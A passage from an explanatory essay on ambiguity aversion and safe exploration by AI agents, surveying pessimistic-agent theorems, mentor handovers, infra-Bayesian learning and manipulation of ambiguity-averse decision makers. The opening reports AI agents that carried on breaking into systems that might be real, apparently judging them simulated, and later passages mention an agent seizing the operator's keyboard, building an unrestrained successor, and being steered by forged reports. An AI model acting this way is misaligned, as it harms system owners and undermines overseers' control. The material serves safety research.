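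An agent that planned for the worst plausible case would have stopped once it saw signs that the systems might be real, because breaking into real systems does harm. These models carried on, but the reason may be how likely they judged it that the systems were real, rather than a tolerance for ambiguity. If a model treated it as certain that it was in a simulation, the harm was not ambiguous to it, and even extreme ambiguity aversion would not have stopped it.

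Four incidents can't show how often models behave like this, since a run in which a model stops and asks for help rarely leads to a published investigation. The urn experiments also used different and mostly older models, so nobody has yet shown that the same model is cautious about urns and reckless as an agent. But the incidents are a good reason not to assume that a model that is cautious about urns will also be cautious when it acts. In an urn question, the model is told that the odds are unknown, whereas an agent on a real computer has to notice for itself that its understanding of the situation could be wrong.

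## Can ambiguity aversion keep an exploring agent safe?

An agent that plans for the worst odds it considers possible will turn down some dangerous actions that an agent relying on its best estimate would take. Suppose an action that the agent has never tried gains 1 point if it goes well and loses 100 if it goes badly. The agent's best estimate of the chance of a loss is 0.005, but it can't rule out any chance up to 0.05. If the chance of a loss is *p*, the action is worth an average of

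(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 = 1 − 101*p*,

compared with 0 for doing nothing. That is about +0.5 at the best estimate and −4.05 in the worst case. The action breaks even when *p* is 1/101, or just under 1%.

An agent that follows its best estimate takes the action, and a maxmin agent refuses it. Both would take it if the range stopped at 0.009, where even the worst case is slightly positive, and both would refuse it if the best estimate were above 1/101. Ambiguity aversion changes the decision only when a plausible error in the estimate would turn a good bet into a bad one. The maxmin agent would also take the action if a bad outcome lost 1 point instead of 100, because the action would then be worth at least 0.90 anywhere in the range, even though the odds would be just as unclear. An agent that averages the best estimate and the worst case, as Ellsberg suggested, follows a milder rule, but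 it still refuses unless it gives the best estimate more than 89% of the weight.

Trying the action is a dangerous way to find out more. To be 95% confident that the chance of a loss is below 1/101, the agent would need about 300 tries without a loss. Even if its estimate of 0.005 is right, there is a 78% chance that at least one of those tries will cause a loss. An agent that can recover from a loss might accept that, but one that could destroy a company's only copy of its records needs another source of information.

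A defender of subjective expected utility could say that the mistake is the estimate of 0.005. An agent that treated every chance from 0 to 0.05 as equally likely would put the average chance of a loss at 0.025, value the action at about −1.5, and refuse it without being ambiguity averse. Ambiguity aversion matters most when an agent's single estimate is too confident, or when the agent has no good reason to weight the possible chances one way rather than another.

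### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

Being cautious doesn't always help an agent choose an action. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes an agent with two untried actions, one of which permanently leads to a reward of 1 and the other to a reward of 0. The agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so neither is the cautious choice, and it needs help from someone who knows more.

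Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that combines worst-case planning with help from a mentor, who may be a person or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. **It weighs the possible worlds.** The agent has a large set of world-models. Each one predicts what the agent will observe after any sequence of actions, and what reward it will get, from 0 to 1. The agent gives each model a weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.
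2. **It makes a shortlist.** Starting with the model that has the most weight, it adds models until their combined weight exceeds a number β, which its designers choose. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.
3. **It plans for the worst model.** For each plan, it finds the lowest expected future reward under any model on the shortlist. It prefers the plan for which this figure is highest.
4. **It decides whether to ask.** It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If the result beats its own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case figure is 0.

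Suppose the agent can run a new command or a familiar script, and has three models of what the command does:

| Model of the command | Weight | Value of running it | Value of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and harmless | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Slow but harmless | 0.07 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Destroys the records | 0.03 | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.95, the shortlist includes only the first two models, because their weights sum to 0.97. The command's worst value is 0.7, so the agent prefers it. With β = 0.98, the shortlist includes all three models, the command's worst value drops to 0, and the agent prefers the script. An agent that averaged over the models would value the command at 0.86 and run it. Because models that predict badly drop off the shortlist, the pessimistic agent can still learn that an unfamiliar action is safe, for example by watching the mentor take it.

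Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns unprecedented events, meaning anything that hasn't yet happened in the agent's history. For any such event, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause it for the first time, though the mentor might.

The proof uses a model that matches the true world exactly until the event happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until then, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their weights. If β is high enough, the model stays on the shortlist, and every plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another plan or, if every plan scores 0, hands over to the mentor. It does this without needing to be told what the event is or that it would be bad.

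If this gloomy model starts with a weight of *w*, the theorem holds with δ = (1 − β) / *w*. For example, if *w* is 0.001, keeping δ to 1% requires a β of 0.99999. The theorem assumes that:

- the true world is among the agent's models;
- the set contains every model that a computer could run within some limit on time and memory;
- a program can recognise the event within a somewhat tighter time limit.

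The protection ends once an event has a precedent. If the mentor deletes a database, the theorem no longer covers the agent deleting one, though it may still cover deleting one that has no backup.

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, in the long run, the agent's expected future reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position, and that the probability of asking for help falls to 0. They assume that the agent's models include the truth about the world and the mentor, that the agent discounts future rewards, and that actual rewards stay above some positive minimum. They don't prove how long this takes. Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, an agent that had already wrecked its surroundings could still match the mentor if the mentor could do no better from there. Only the safety theorem addresses whether the agent causes such damage.

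The agent can also do better than its mentor by choosing better among the actions the mentor might take. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and an action that earns 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. But as the agent's pessimism β approaches 1, the probability that it never takes an action the mentor would never take also approaches 1, provided a program can check quickly enough whether an action is of this kind.

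Cohen and Hutter also offer an informal, unproven argument about tampering as motivation. An agent might be unsure whether its reward is the number an operator types or how satisfied the operator is. An ordinary agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent with both models on its shortlist would value this plan no more highly than its value under the second model, where it presumably leaves the operator dissatisfied.

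### Caution without worst-case planning

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar results from an ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over its models. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that a reward of −*L* is possible, for some large *L*. After a long run of good rewards, it expects little benefit from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger this, even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1, because 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1.

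The mentor also takes over at random for stretches, so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does. The chance of a stretch beginning is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor grows only slightly faster than *T*^(2/3) over *T* steps, whereas the 2020 agent had no such proven rate.

Their safety theorem gives the size of *L* needed for the agent never to cause an event before a mentor does. The required *L* doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event. Their limit on the expected number of safety handovers is proportional to *L*, so protection against more complicated events may mean many more handovers.

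This agent maximises expected value under a single probability distribution, so it isn't ambiguity averse. It is cautious because it assigns a non-negligible probability to a huge loss in any situation unlike those it has seen. Engineers can therefore make an agent cautious by changing what it believes about unfamiliar situations instead of its attitude to unknown odds.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

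Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when an agent should ask for help. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances over all rounds. Small dangers accumulate quickly, so a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds gives only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout.

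Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough run, even if the mentor would never cause one. This is because situations can be so varied that the mentor's answer in one reveals nothing about most of the others.

Plaut and colleagues then prove that an agent can succeed under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The second, which they call local generalisation, is that the loss from copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations.

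The agent mostly follows whichever patterns have matched the mentor best so far, and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks when it is about to take an action that it has never seen the mentor choose in a similar enough situation. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks approaches 0, and so does its total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

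This can take a very long time. If a single number describes each situation, the upper limit on the share of rounds with a request is *T*^(−1/6) after *T* rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms. That is 10% for a million rounds. If each situation takes ten numbers to describe, the limit is *T*^(−1/42), or 72% for the same million rounds.

The rule resembles worst-case planning. The distance to a familiar situation limits how much harm copying an old answer could do, and the agent asks for help when that distance is too large, even if it has no particular reason to expect harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. The agent's average shortfall against the mentor still falls to 0, and so does its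 rate of asking. Both guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is, because an agent that does no worse than a reckless mentor also satisfies them.

Plaut also describes an experiment in which 12 language models worked through 144 simulated tasks with software tools. The models had no mentor, but one version of the prompt told them to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harmful consequences, which is close to a worst-case rule. On a scale from 0 to 3, this instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01.

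A language model did the scoring. The experiment had no version that asked the models to be careful without mentioning quitting, so the improvement could come partly from a general reminder about safety. The improvement also doesn't show the models' own attitude to ambiguity, since the more effective prompt told them when to stop.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

Cohen and Hutter's theorems require the true world to be among the agent's models. A real agent can hardly meet that condition exactly, because the world contains the agent itself, as well as people and other systems at least as complicated as the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others began publishing in 2020, relaxes the condition by allowing incomplete hypotheses.

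An ordinary hypothesis about a slot machine gives an exact chance of winning. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis might specify only that the chance is at least 40%, and leave open whether it changes from round to round or depends on what the player does. The agent represents this hypothesis as a set of probability distributions and applies the maxmin rule to the set. The agent can still assign ordinary probabilities to hypotheses where it has grounds for them.

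When an observation rules out some possible futures, a Bayesian agent stops considering them. An agent using the infra-Bayesian update keeps track of what its plan would have earned in those futures, so the plan that looked best at the start still looks best later.

According to *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a good learner of this kind earns an average reward about as high as the best guarantee offered by any hypothesis that is true of its environment, or higher. If machine A wins at least 40% of the time and machine B at least 60%, and the agent has a hypothesis for each fact, it should end up winning about 60% of the time or more. For bandit problems, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a limit on regret that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so playing four times as many rounds roughly halves the limit on the average loss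 per round. But low average regret doesn't rule out a single disaster, so these results don't replace a safety theorem.

Aryal and colleagues built a small working agent and published their experiments in May 2026. In a bandit whose odds changed unpredictably each round, the agent was right to keep taking the option with the higher minimum chance of winning, because past results didn't predict future ones. At worst, it gets 0.3 fewer wins per round than it could have, compared with 0.5 fewer for an agent that always takes the other option. They note that a Bayesian agent that treated all the allowed odds as equally likely would make the same choice.

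The agent did learn in the experiment with a trap, where the option that paid more often could lose 1,000 points in risky worlds. The reported regrets imply that this loss occurred on about 1% of tries. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which option paid more often, and treated as ambiguous only whether the world was risky. It used early results to identify the option that paid more often, then avoided it because in the worst case that option was the trap.

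| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, which is the average regret from trying the trap once. That was acceptable because a single try rarely caused the loss. If the first try had always been fatal, this way of learning would have failed.

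In mostly safe worlds, caution lost a median of 39.6 points per run. Even an agent that chose the trap in all 100 rounds of every risky world would lose only 9.6 points per run on average, because just 1% of worlds are risky. The worst-case rule therefore loses about four times as many points as it could save, unless the 1,000-point penalty is too small for the harm it represents.

### Dangers the agent has no model of

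Worst-case planning covers only the cases the agent considers. In the opening example, an agent that believed the chance of a loss was at most 0.009 would take the action, no matter how ambiguity averse it was. If the true chance were 0.05, it would lose about 4 points per try on average.

Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that this is the usual situation. An agent trained to manage modelled risks remains exposed to "unknown unknowns", possibilities nobody thought to include, and overconfidence may make it more vulnerable to them. They compare this to the subprime mortgage crisis, in which people optimised against models that wrongly assumed defaults on high-risk loans could not become highly correlated. They also point out that testing a single agent does not reveal a danger of deploying many copies. If hundreds of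 self-driving cars share a blind spot, they could all fail on the same day in the same rare weather.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem is a partial answer, because it covers events the designers never thought of. But the agent needs a vast set of models, including one for every event a program could recognise in time. A practical agent has to detect unfamiliar situations with less computation, which is hard.

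Plaut describes tests with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The agent could ask for help, but timing its requests with any of several established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs worked no better than asking at random. The new levels looked much like the old ones, so there may have been little unfamiliarity to detect.

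Lehman and colleagues prefer agents that recognise and adapt to new kinds of situation as they arise. They take inspiration from evolution, in which varied organisms keep appearing and those that fail die out. That process may make the survivors robust, but it isn't a safe way to explore if a single failure would be unacceptable.

### When the worst case forbids everything

An agent that considers enough possibilities can find a disastrous one for every action. All plans then have the same worst-case value, so maxmin can't rank them. Cohen and Hutter's agent then hands control to its mentor. They prove that this trigger occurs only finitely often, but the proof assumes that real rewards never fall to the agent's worst-case minimum. Without a mentor, the agent would have to choose arbitrarily or stop.

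Caution can do harm even when it doesn't stop an agent completely. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible result did more harm than good. *Feeling Optimistic?* (Beard, Butts and Gu, 2023) describes simulated robots that avoided unknown parts of a map, so they stayed near a small reward and missed a larger one beyond their planning horizon. In the paper's tests, cautious planning worked well in fairly predictable environments, but optimistic planning did better in complex ones, where each observation was less informative. The tests measured reward in a simulation, so they are weak evidence about irreversible harm.

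The usual remedy is to leave out the least plausible models, as β does, but this also weakens the protection. In the three-model example, lowering β from 0.98 to 0.95 drops the model in which the command destroys the records, and this lets the agent run the command.

### When refusing is the dangerous choice

Suppose the agent has to choose between the untried action and a familiar one that also gains 1 or loses 100, but has a known 4% chance of a loss. A maxmin agent prefers the familiar action, which is worth −3.04, because the untried action is worth −4.05 in the worst case. Yet on the best estimate, the familiar action is eight times as likely to cause the loss. Ambiguity aversion makes the agent less safe here if the best estimate is even roughly right.

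Doing nothing can also cause harm. An agent that finds a security hole may not know whether its repair will crash the server, but leaving the hole open exposes the server to attack. Suppose waiting gains nothing and carries up to a 10% chance of losing 100 points. The worst-case expected value of waiting is then −10, so a maxmin agent would choose an untried repair whose worst case is −4.05. Worst-case planning can handle such choices if the agent's models include the dangers of waiting, but it fails if the designers assume that waiting is always safe.

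Plaut accepts that some risks are necessary and suggests that the agent pass decisions about them to a supervisor, who may choose to take them. The supervisor may take too long to answer, so the agent also needs something safe to do in the meantime. For an agent halfway through moving a database, that might mean finishing the current step rather than stopping at once.

### When no mentor is good enough

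Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead some developers to do so anyway. In Plaut and Liaw's model, an agent without a mentor can either act or follow a fallback that always earns 0. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in situations like those in its training, and that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar. It explores situations close to familiar ones, identifies areas where acting turns out badly, and always uses the fallback in very unfamiliar situations. Its average regret falls to 0 if each situation is an independent draw from the same distribution.

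*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) analyses this kind of abstention and calls the resulting loss "the price of caution". Its upper bound on total regret grows roughly as *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Without constants and logarithms, the bound over a million rounds averages 0.01 per round when *n* is 1 and 0.32 when *n* is 10. Some of this regret can be unavoidable, because an agent that never acts in very unfamiliar situations also misses the ones where acting would have gone well.

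A mentor who is less able than the agent creates a different problem. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent treats good and bad novelties alike, so it may never achieve an outcome that requires better performance than any mentor can manage. Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful about ordinary tasks. They suspect that people very often miss patterns in their surroundings that are at least 99% likely to be real, which a 99% pessimistic agent could exploit.

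The mentor also has to be safe in whatever situation the agent leaves behind. A surgeon who would never have made a particular cut may still be unable to repair it. Ebtekar and Cohen also suggest that the agent could build a successor without the same restraints. The mentor might then be unable to stop the successor, even after taking control of the original agent.

### From theorems to working agents

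No computer can run Ebtekar and Cohen's agent exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's is practical only with very simple sets of models. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's method keeps a weight for every candidate policy, and its guarantee assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Aryal and colleagues' agent runs only on problems with a few possible outcomes and small sets of hypotheses.

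Engineers can copy parts of these designs, such as by having an agent ask for help when a detector marks a situation as unfamiliar, or by training ambiguity aversion into a neural network, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did. The theorems don't cover such approximations, so each one needs its own tests, including tests with dangers absent from its training.

### When the safety claim holds

Ambiguity aversion is most likely to make an exploring agent safer when a mistake would be severe and irreversible, the agent has a safe fallback, and its models include the truth or at least a true partial description. If an agent is about to run an undocumented command on a company's only copy of its records, the possible harm is severe and permanent, so refusing is worth the delay and the lost chance to learn. If the company could instead restore the records from a backup with a loss of 1 point, refusing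 would give up a gain for little protection.

The agent also has good alternatives, such as asking the owner of the records or testing the command on copies in a separate folder. But if the owner is away and the old system will fail tonight, keeping the records where they are is no longer a safe fallback.

Whether the agent has the right models is the hardest condition to check. The agent will treat the test as dangerous only if it considers that the command might affect files outside the test folder. If the copied files contain links back to the originals and none of the agent's models allows for this, running the command will look safe under every model, and no amount of ambiguity aversion will stop the agent from running it.

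## Can others exploit an ambiguity-averse agent?

Someone who controls what an ambiguity-averse agent learns, and when, can sometimes get it to give up something of value for nothing in return. This works on dynamically inconsistent agents, which make a plan and then prefer to depart from it when they receive information they had anticipated. An agent that keeps to its plans avoids this loss, though an opponent may still manipulate it in other ways. Ambiguity aversion can also protect an agent, because people who offer bets whose odds the agent doesn't know often know the odds themselves.

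### Paying to end up where it started

Take the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A maxmin agent considers every mix possible, and its utility equals its winnings in dollars. It holds a ticket that pays $100 on "red or yellow". A trader then makes two offers:

1. **Before the draw,** the trader offers to exchange the ticket for one on "black or yellow", for a fee of $30. The agent accepts, because the lowest expected payoff is $33.33 for its own ticket and $66.67 for the new one.
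2. **After the draw,** the trader looks at the ball and truthfully announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the trader offers to exchange the tickets back for another $30.

The agent accepts again. If the urn holds no black balls, a ball that isn't yellow must be red. If it holds 60, the chance of red is 30 in 90. Updating each prior this way puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. The agent's current ticket now has a worst-case expected payoff of $0, while its old one has a worst-case expected payoff of $33.33.

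| Ball drawn | Payoff from keeping the first ticket | Payoff after the exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $40 |
| Black | $0 | −$60 |
| Yellow | $100 | $70 |

The agent ends up $30 or $60 worse off whatever the colour. The trader doesn't need to lie or know the mix.

A less ambiguity-averse agent loses less money. If the agent's priors put the chance of black between 1/4 and 5/12, it would pay at most $8.33 for the first exchange and $1.59 for the second. The trader also needs a new urn for each round, because the agent has no reason to swap again once it has its old ticket back.

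Other theories of ambiguity aversion face the same difficulty. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the prize for yellow can no longer affect its winnings. An agent that considers only what can still happen must therefore have the same preference between red and black whether or not yellow carried a prize. If it now prefers red, it abandons its plan to hold "black or yellow". If it prefers black, it abandons the other typical choice, betting on "red" when yellow pays nothing.

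### The case against calling it rational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that such consequences count against treating Ellsberg's choices as rational. In a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, they work through examples and ask whether people would stand by their choices after seeing the consequences. They make three main charges in the draft, restated here for the urn with 30 red balls.

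The first is dynamic inconsistency. An agent that doesn't foresee that it will change its mind can end up with a bet that pays less in every case than one it could have taken at the start.

An agent that does foresee it may pay to avoid information. Suppose it holds "black or yellow", which it values at $66.67, and knows it will swap if it hears that the ball isn't yellow. Hearing the announcement would in effect leave it with "red or yellow", which it values at $33.33. It would therefore pay up to $33.33 to prevent the announcement, even if the swap were free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to a statistician who chooses to ignore some of the available data.

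The third charge is that the agent is sensitive to irrelevant facts. Suppose it can buy a $100 prize on yellow, and will then bet on red or black if the ball isn't yellow. At a price of $30, it buys the prize and plans to bet on black, because "black or yellow" is worth $66.67, or $36.67 after subtracting the price. At $40, it doesn't buy the prize and plans to bet on red, which is worth $33.33. If it keeps to these plans, it bets on black at the lower price and red at the higher one, although it has the same information about the ball and can win the same further prize. Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat this as a version of the sunk-cost mistake, in which people let money they have already spent affect what they do next.

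Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the price matters only because it determines which plan is best at the start. The agent's later choices would differ in the same way if the prize on yellow were free and the agent simply had it in one case and not in the other. More generally, Siniscalchi argues that no theory can combine all of the following:

- an unrestricted attitude to ambiguity;
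- choices that depend only on what can still happen;
- plans that the agent always carries out.

Subjective expected utility has the last two but doesn't allow ambiguity aversion. The main replies to Al-Najjar and Weinstein each give up or restrict one of the three.

### Restricting the priors

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed in 2003 that the agent's set of priors should fit the order in which information arrives. If the chance of "not yellow" comes from one prior in the set and the chance of red given "not yellow" comes from another, the prior that combines them must also be in the set. Planning for the worst case one step at a time then gives the same answer as planning for all the steps at once, so the agent has no reason to change its plan later.

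Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that the urn's priors meet this condition if the agent is told whether the ball is red, but not if it is told whether the ball is yellow. If the urn holds 60 yellow balls, the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. If it holds 60 black balls, the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives red a chance of 1/9, but the agent knows the chance is 1/3.

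Adding the missing priors would stop the trader, but one of them describes an urn with only red balls. "Black or yellow" would then have a worst case of zero, so the agent would keep "red or yellow" from the start. It would no longer make the typical Ellsberg choices and would be ignoring what it knows about the urn.

The alternative is to apply the theory only to announcements that cause no trouble. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* explains that Epstein and Schneider had to limit the events they covered because their requirement would otherwise have reduced the theory to expected utility. Such a limit helps little against an opponent who chooses what to announce.

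### Planning for one's own later choices

Siniscalchi prefers an agent that predicts its later choices and picks the best plan it will actually follow. This agent refuses the trader's first offer because it knows it would swap back. It may still pay to avoid an announcement, which Siniscalchi attributes to its inability to stick to its plan after hearing the news, not to a dislike of information. If the agent could commit to keeping "black or yellow", the announcement would do it no harm.

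In one of Siniscalchi's examples, information is worth $33.33 to an agent that can commit to a later choice and nothing to one that can't. The information is an announcement of whether the ball drawn is yellow. Without it, the agent can bet only on "red or yellow", worth $33.33, or on "black". With it, the agent can bet on yellow if the ball is yellow, and otherwise choose between red and black. Committing in advance to black would give it "black or yellow", worth $66.67. An agent that can't commit knows it would choose red, so it expects to end up with "red or yellow", which it could have had without the announcement.

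Planning ahead therefore prevents the certain loss, but the agent may still miss useful information or pay someone not to reveal it. It also has to predict its own choices correctly.

### Keeping to the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, instead change how the agent learns. After the announcement, the agent discards the priors that would make it abandon its plan, then applies Bayes' rule to the rest. An agent holding "black or yellow" discards the priors with fewer than 30 black balls. It then puts the chance of black between 1/2 and 2/3, and refuses to pay for a swap.

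An agent that had bet on "red", with no prize on yellow, would instead discard the priors with more than 30 black balls and put the chance of black between 0 and 1/2. The two agents started with the same beliefs and heard the same announcement, but they disagree about the chance of black because they had different plans.

In this example, both agents could avoid disagreeing by keeping only the prior with exactly 30 black balls. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this doesn't always work. In a similar problem with a narrower range of priors, they add an option that pays slightly more than half the prize on either red or black. Keeping to the plan then requires the chance of red to be at least 19/36 in one case and at most 17/36 in the other, so no single prior can meet both requirements.

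Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a fact about the past shouldn't change what an agent believes about the ball. Siniscalchi illustrates a related worry with an agent that treats the odds as ambiguous or as known depending on what yellow would have paid, although its information is the same in both cases. Nehring, responding to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is more willing to accept dependence on context and proposes that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity.

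The method also has the practical drawback that the agent must remember its plan and the options it had. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms that they describe as easy to implement. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that the agent has to work out its full plan before it can update. A Bayesian agent can wait and work out its best action only for the news it receives, which may be far less work when many things could happen.

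### Choosing a whole policy in advance

An agent can also keep to a plan by choosing a policy before it observes anything. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Critics of maxmin have argued that ambiguity aversion disappears when an agent chooses this way.

Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. Two bets on it cost 50 cents each. One pays $1.10 on heads, and the other pays $1.10 on tails. A maxmin agent refuses either bet on its own, since each has a worst-case average profit of 0.4 × $1.10 − $0.50 = −$0.06. It accepts both together, because they guarantee a profit of 10 cents.

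Suppose a separate, fair coin determines which of the two bets the agent is offered. The unknown chance of heads then cancels out, just as the unknown mix of colours does when a bettor flips a coin to choose a colour in Ellsberg's urn. Accepting whichever bet is offered wins half the time and earns 0.5 × $1.10 − $0.50 = 5 cents on average. An agent that chooses its policy before the fair coin lands will accept, but if it waits to see which bet it gets, it will refuse and earn nothing. It would therefore rather not see the fair coin, or would commit in advance to accepting.

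Defenders of maxmin can reply that this depends on the bets balancing each other. If the agent knows it will only ever be offered the bet on heads, or only the bet on tails, every policy that accepts that bet has a worst case of −6 cents, so choosing in advance changes nothing.

A Bayesian agent might also refuse one of these bets, but no single probability of heads would lead it to refuse both. It would refuse the bet on heads if it put the chance of heads below about 0.45, perhaps because it suspected the person offering the bet. It would refuse the bet on tails only if it put the chance of heads above about 0.55. An agent that chooses a policy can therefore still show ambiguity aversion, although it no longer does so in every case.

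If an opponent can adjust the unknown coin after seeing the fair one, the opponent can make heads unlikely when the agent bets on heads and likely when it bets on tails. Accepting then loses 6 cents on average, so the agent should refuse.

In the urn example, an agent can commit to holding "black or yellow" whatever the trader announces. It then still makes Ellsberg's typical choice but never pays to swap back. Infra-Bayesian agents have a similar safeguard. But a real agent can't foresee every message, and an unexpected offer may force it to plan again.

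### Manufactured ambiguity

An opponent can create ambiguity with a vague message, even when the odds were known. Beauchêne, Li and Li developed a theory of this in 2019. *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020) illustrates it with a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo. A new policy is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose it is worth 2 to the voter if good and −1 if bad, while the status quo is worth 0. Without further information, the voter chooses the new policy, which is worth 0.5 on average.

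With ordinary evidence, the politician can get the voter to keep the status quo at most three quarters of the time. The politician could reach that maximum by commissioning a study that produces a warning every time if the policy is bad and half the time if it is good. After a warning, there is a 2/3 chance that the policy is bad, which is just enough to make the status quo as attractive as the new policy.

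The politician can do better with an ambiguous study. It reports "A" if the policy is good and "B" if it is bad, or the reverse, and the voter isn't told which. Either letter could therefore mean that the policy is certainly good or certainly bad. A maxmin voter who considers both possibilities plans for the bad one and keeps the status quo, whichever letter appears. The voter gives up 0.5 on average, which ignoring the report would have avoided.

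The method fails if the voter chooses a policy before seeing the report. Always choosing the new policy is worth 0.5 whatever the letters mean. Cheng proves more generally that a maxmin sender gains nothing from ambiguity against a maxmin receiver who keeps to the best plan. That plan is also the best response to one of the possible ordinary messages, so the sender could have done at least as well with that message. Cheng concludes that the gains Beauchêne, Li and Li found come from dynamic inconsistency. He also cites an experiment by Shishkin and Ortoleva in which most people facing a report like this one chose as a receiver who keeps to the plan would.

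The sender can sometimes gain from a plan-keeping receiver if the sender is less averse to ambiguity than the receiver. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a regulator that tests banks and an investor who chooses among three investments. The regulator wants the test to be informative, but a fully trustworthy bad result would push the investor into harmful speculation. With known odds, the regulator's best policy is equivalent to running a fully informative test 75% of the time and a useless one otherwise. When the odds are ambiguous, an ambiguity-averse investor gives extra weight to the useless test. In one version of the example, the regulator can therefore raise the chance of the informative test to 78% while the investor acts as if it were still 75%. The average payoff rises from 1.25 to 1.28 for both of them.

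Cheng and colleagues show that a receiver who keeps to its plans is never worse off with ambiguous messages than with no messages, so the sender influences this receiver but hardly exploits it. A receiver who abandons its plans can end up worse off. They also find that the sender can't gain from ambiguity if a plan-keeping receiver has only two possible actions, or if the sender already knows how the ambiguity will resolve and the receiver takes this into account.

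The rules of an auction, vote or contract, which economists call a mechanism, can also introduce ambiguity. Bose and Renou showed in 2014 that a designer can use a mediator with ambiguous messages to bring about outcomes that ordinary rules can't. According to Cheng and colleagues, nearly all earlier work on ambiguity in mechanisms and messages relies on dynamic inconsistency.

### When the counterpart supplies the reading

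A language model agent that buys services or negotiates contracts may rely on documents, reviews and messages written by people who profit from its decision. If it handles ambiguity like a maxmin agent, these people could steer it by creating doubt. This is a hypothesis, since a preference for an urn with known odds doesn't show how a model would respond to such messages.

Suppose the agent is choosing a backup service. According to independent records, one service fails between 1% and 3% of the time, and a competitor's service has a documented failure rate of 5%. The competitor publishes a false report that the first service fails 10% of the time. If the agent can't rule this out, its range for the first service becomes 1% to 10%, and a maxmin agent switches to the competitor, even if it thinks the report is probably false. An agent that averages over the possibilities, and expects a 2%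 failure rate if the report is false, would switch only if it thought the report had more than a 37.5% chance of being true.

Committing to a plan doesn't solve this problem, because the false report changes the agent's priors before the agent makes the plan. The theorems about receivers who keep to their plans assume that the receiver knows which kinds of message are possible, and a forged report breaks that assumption.

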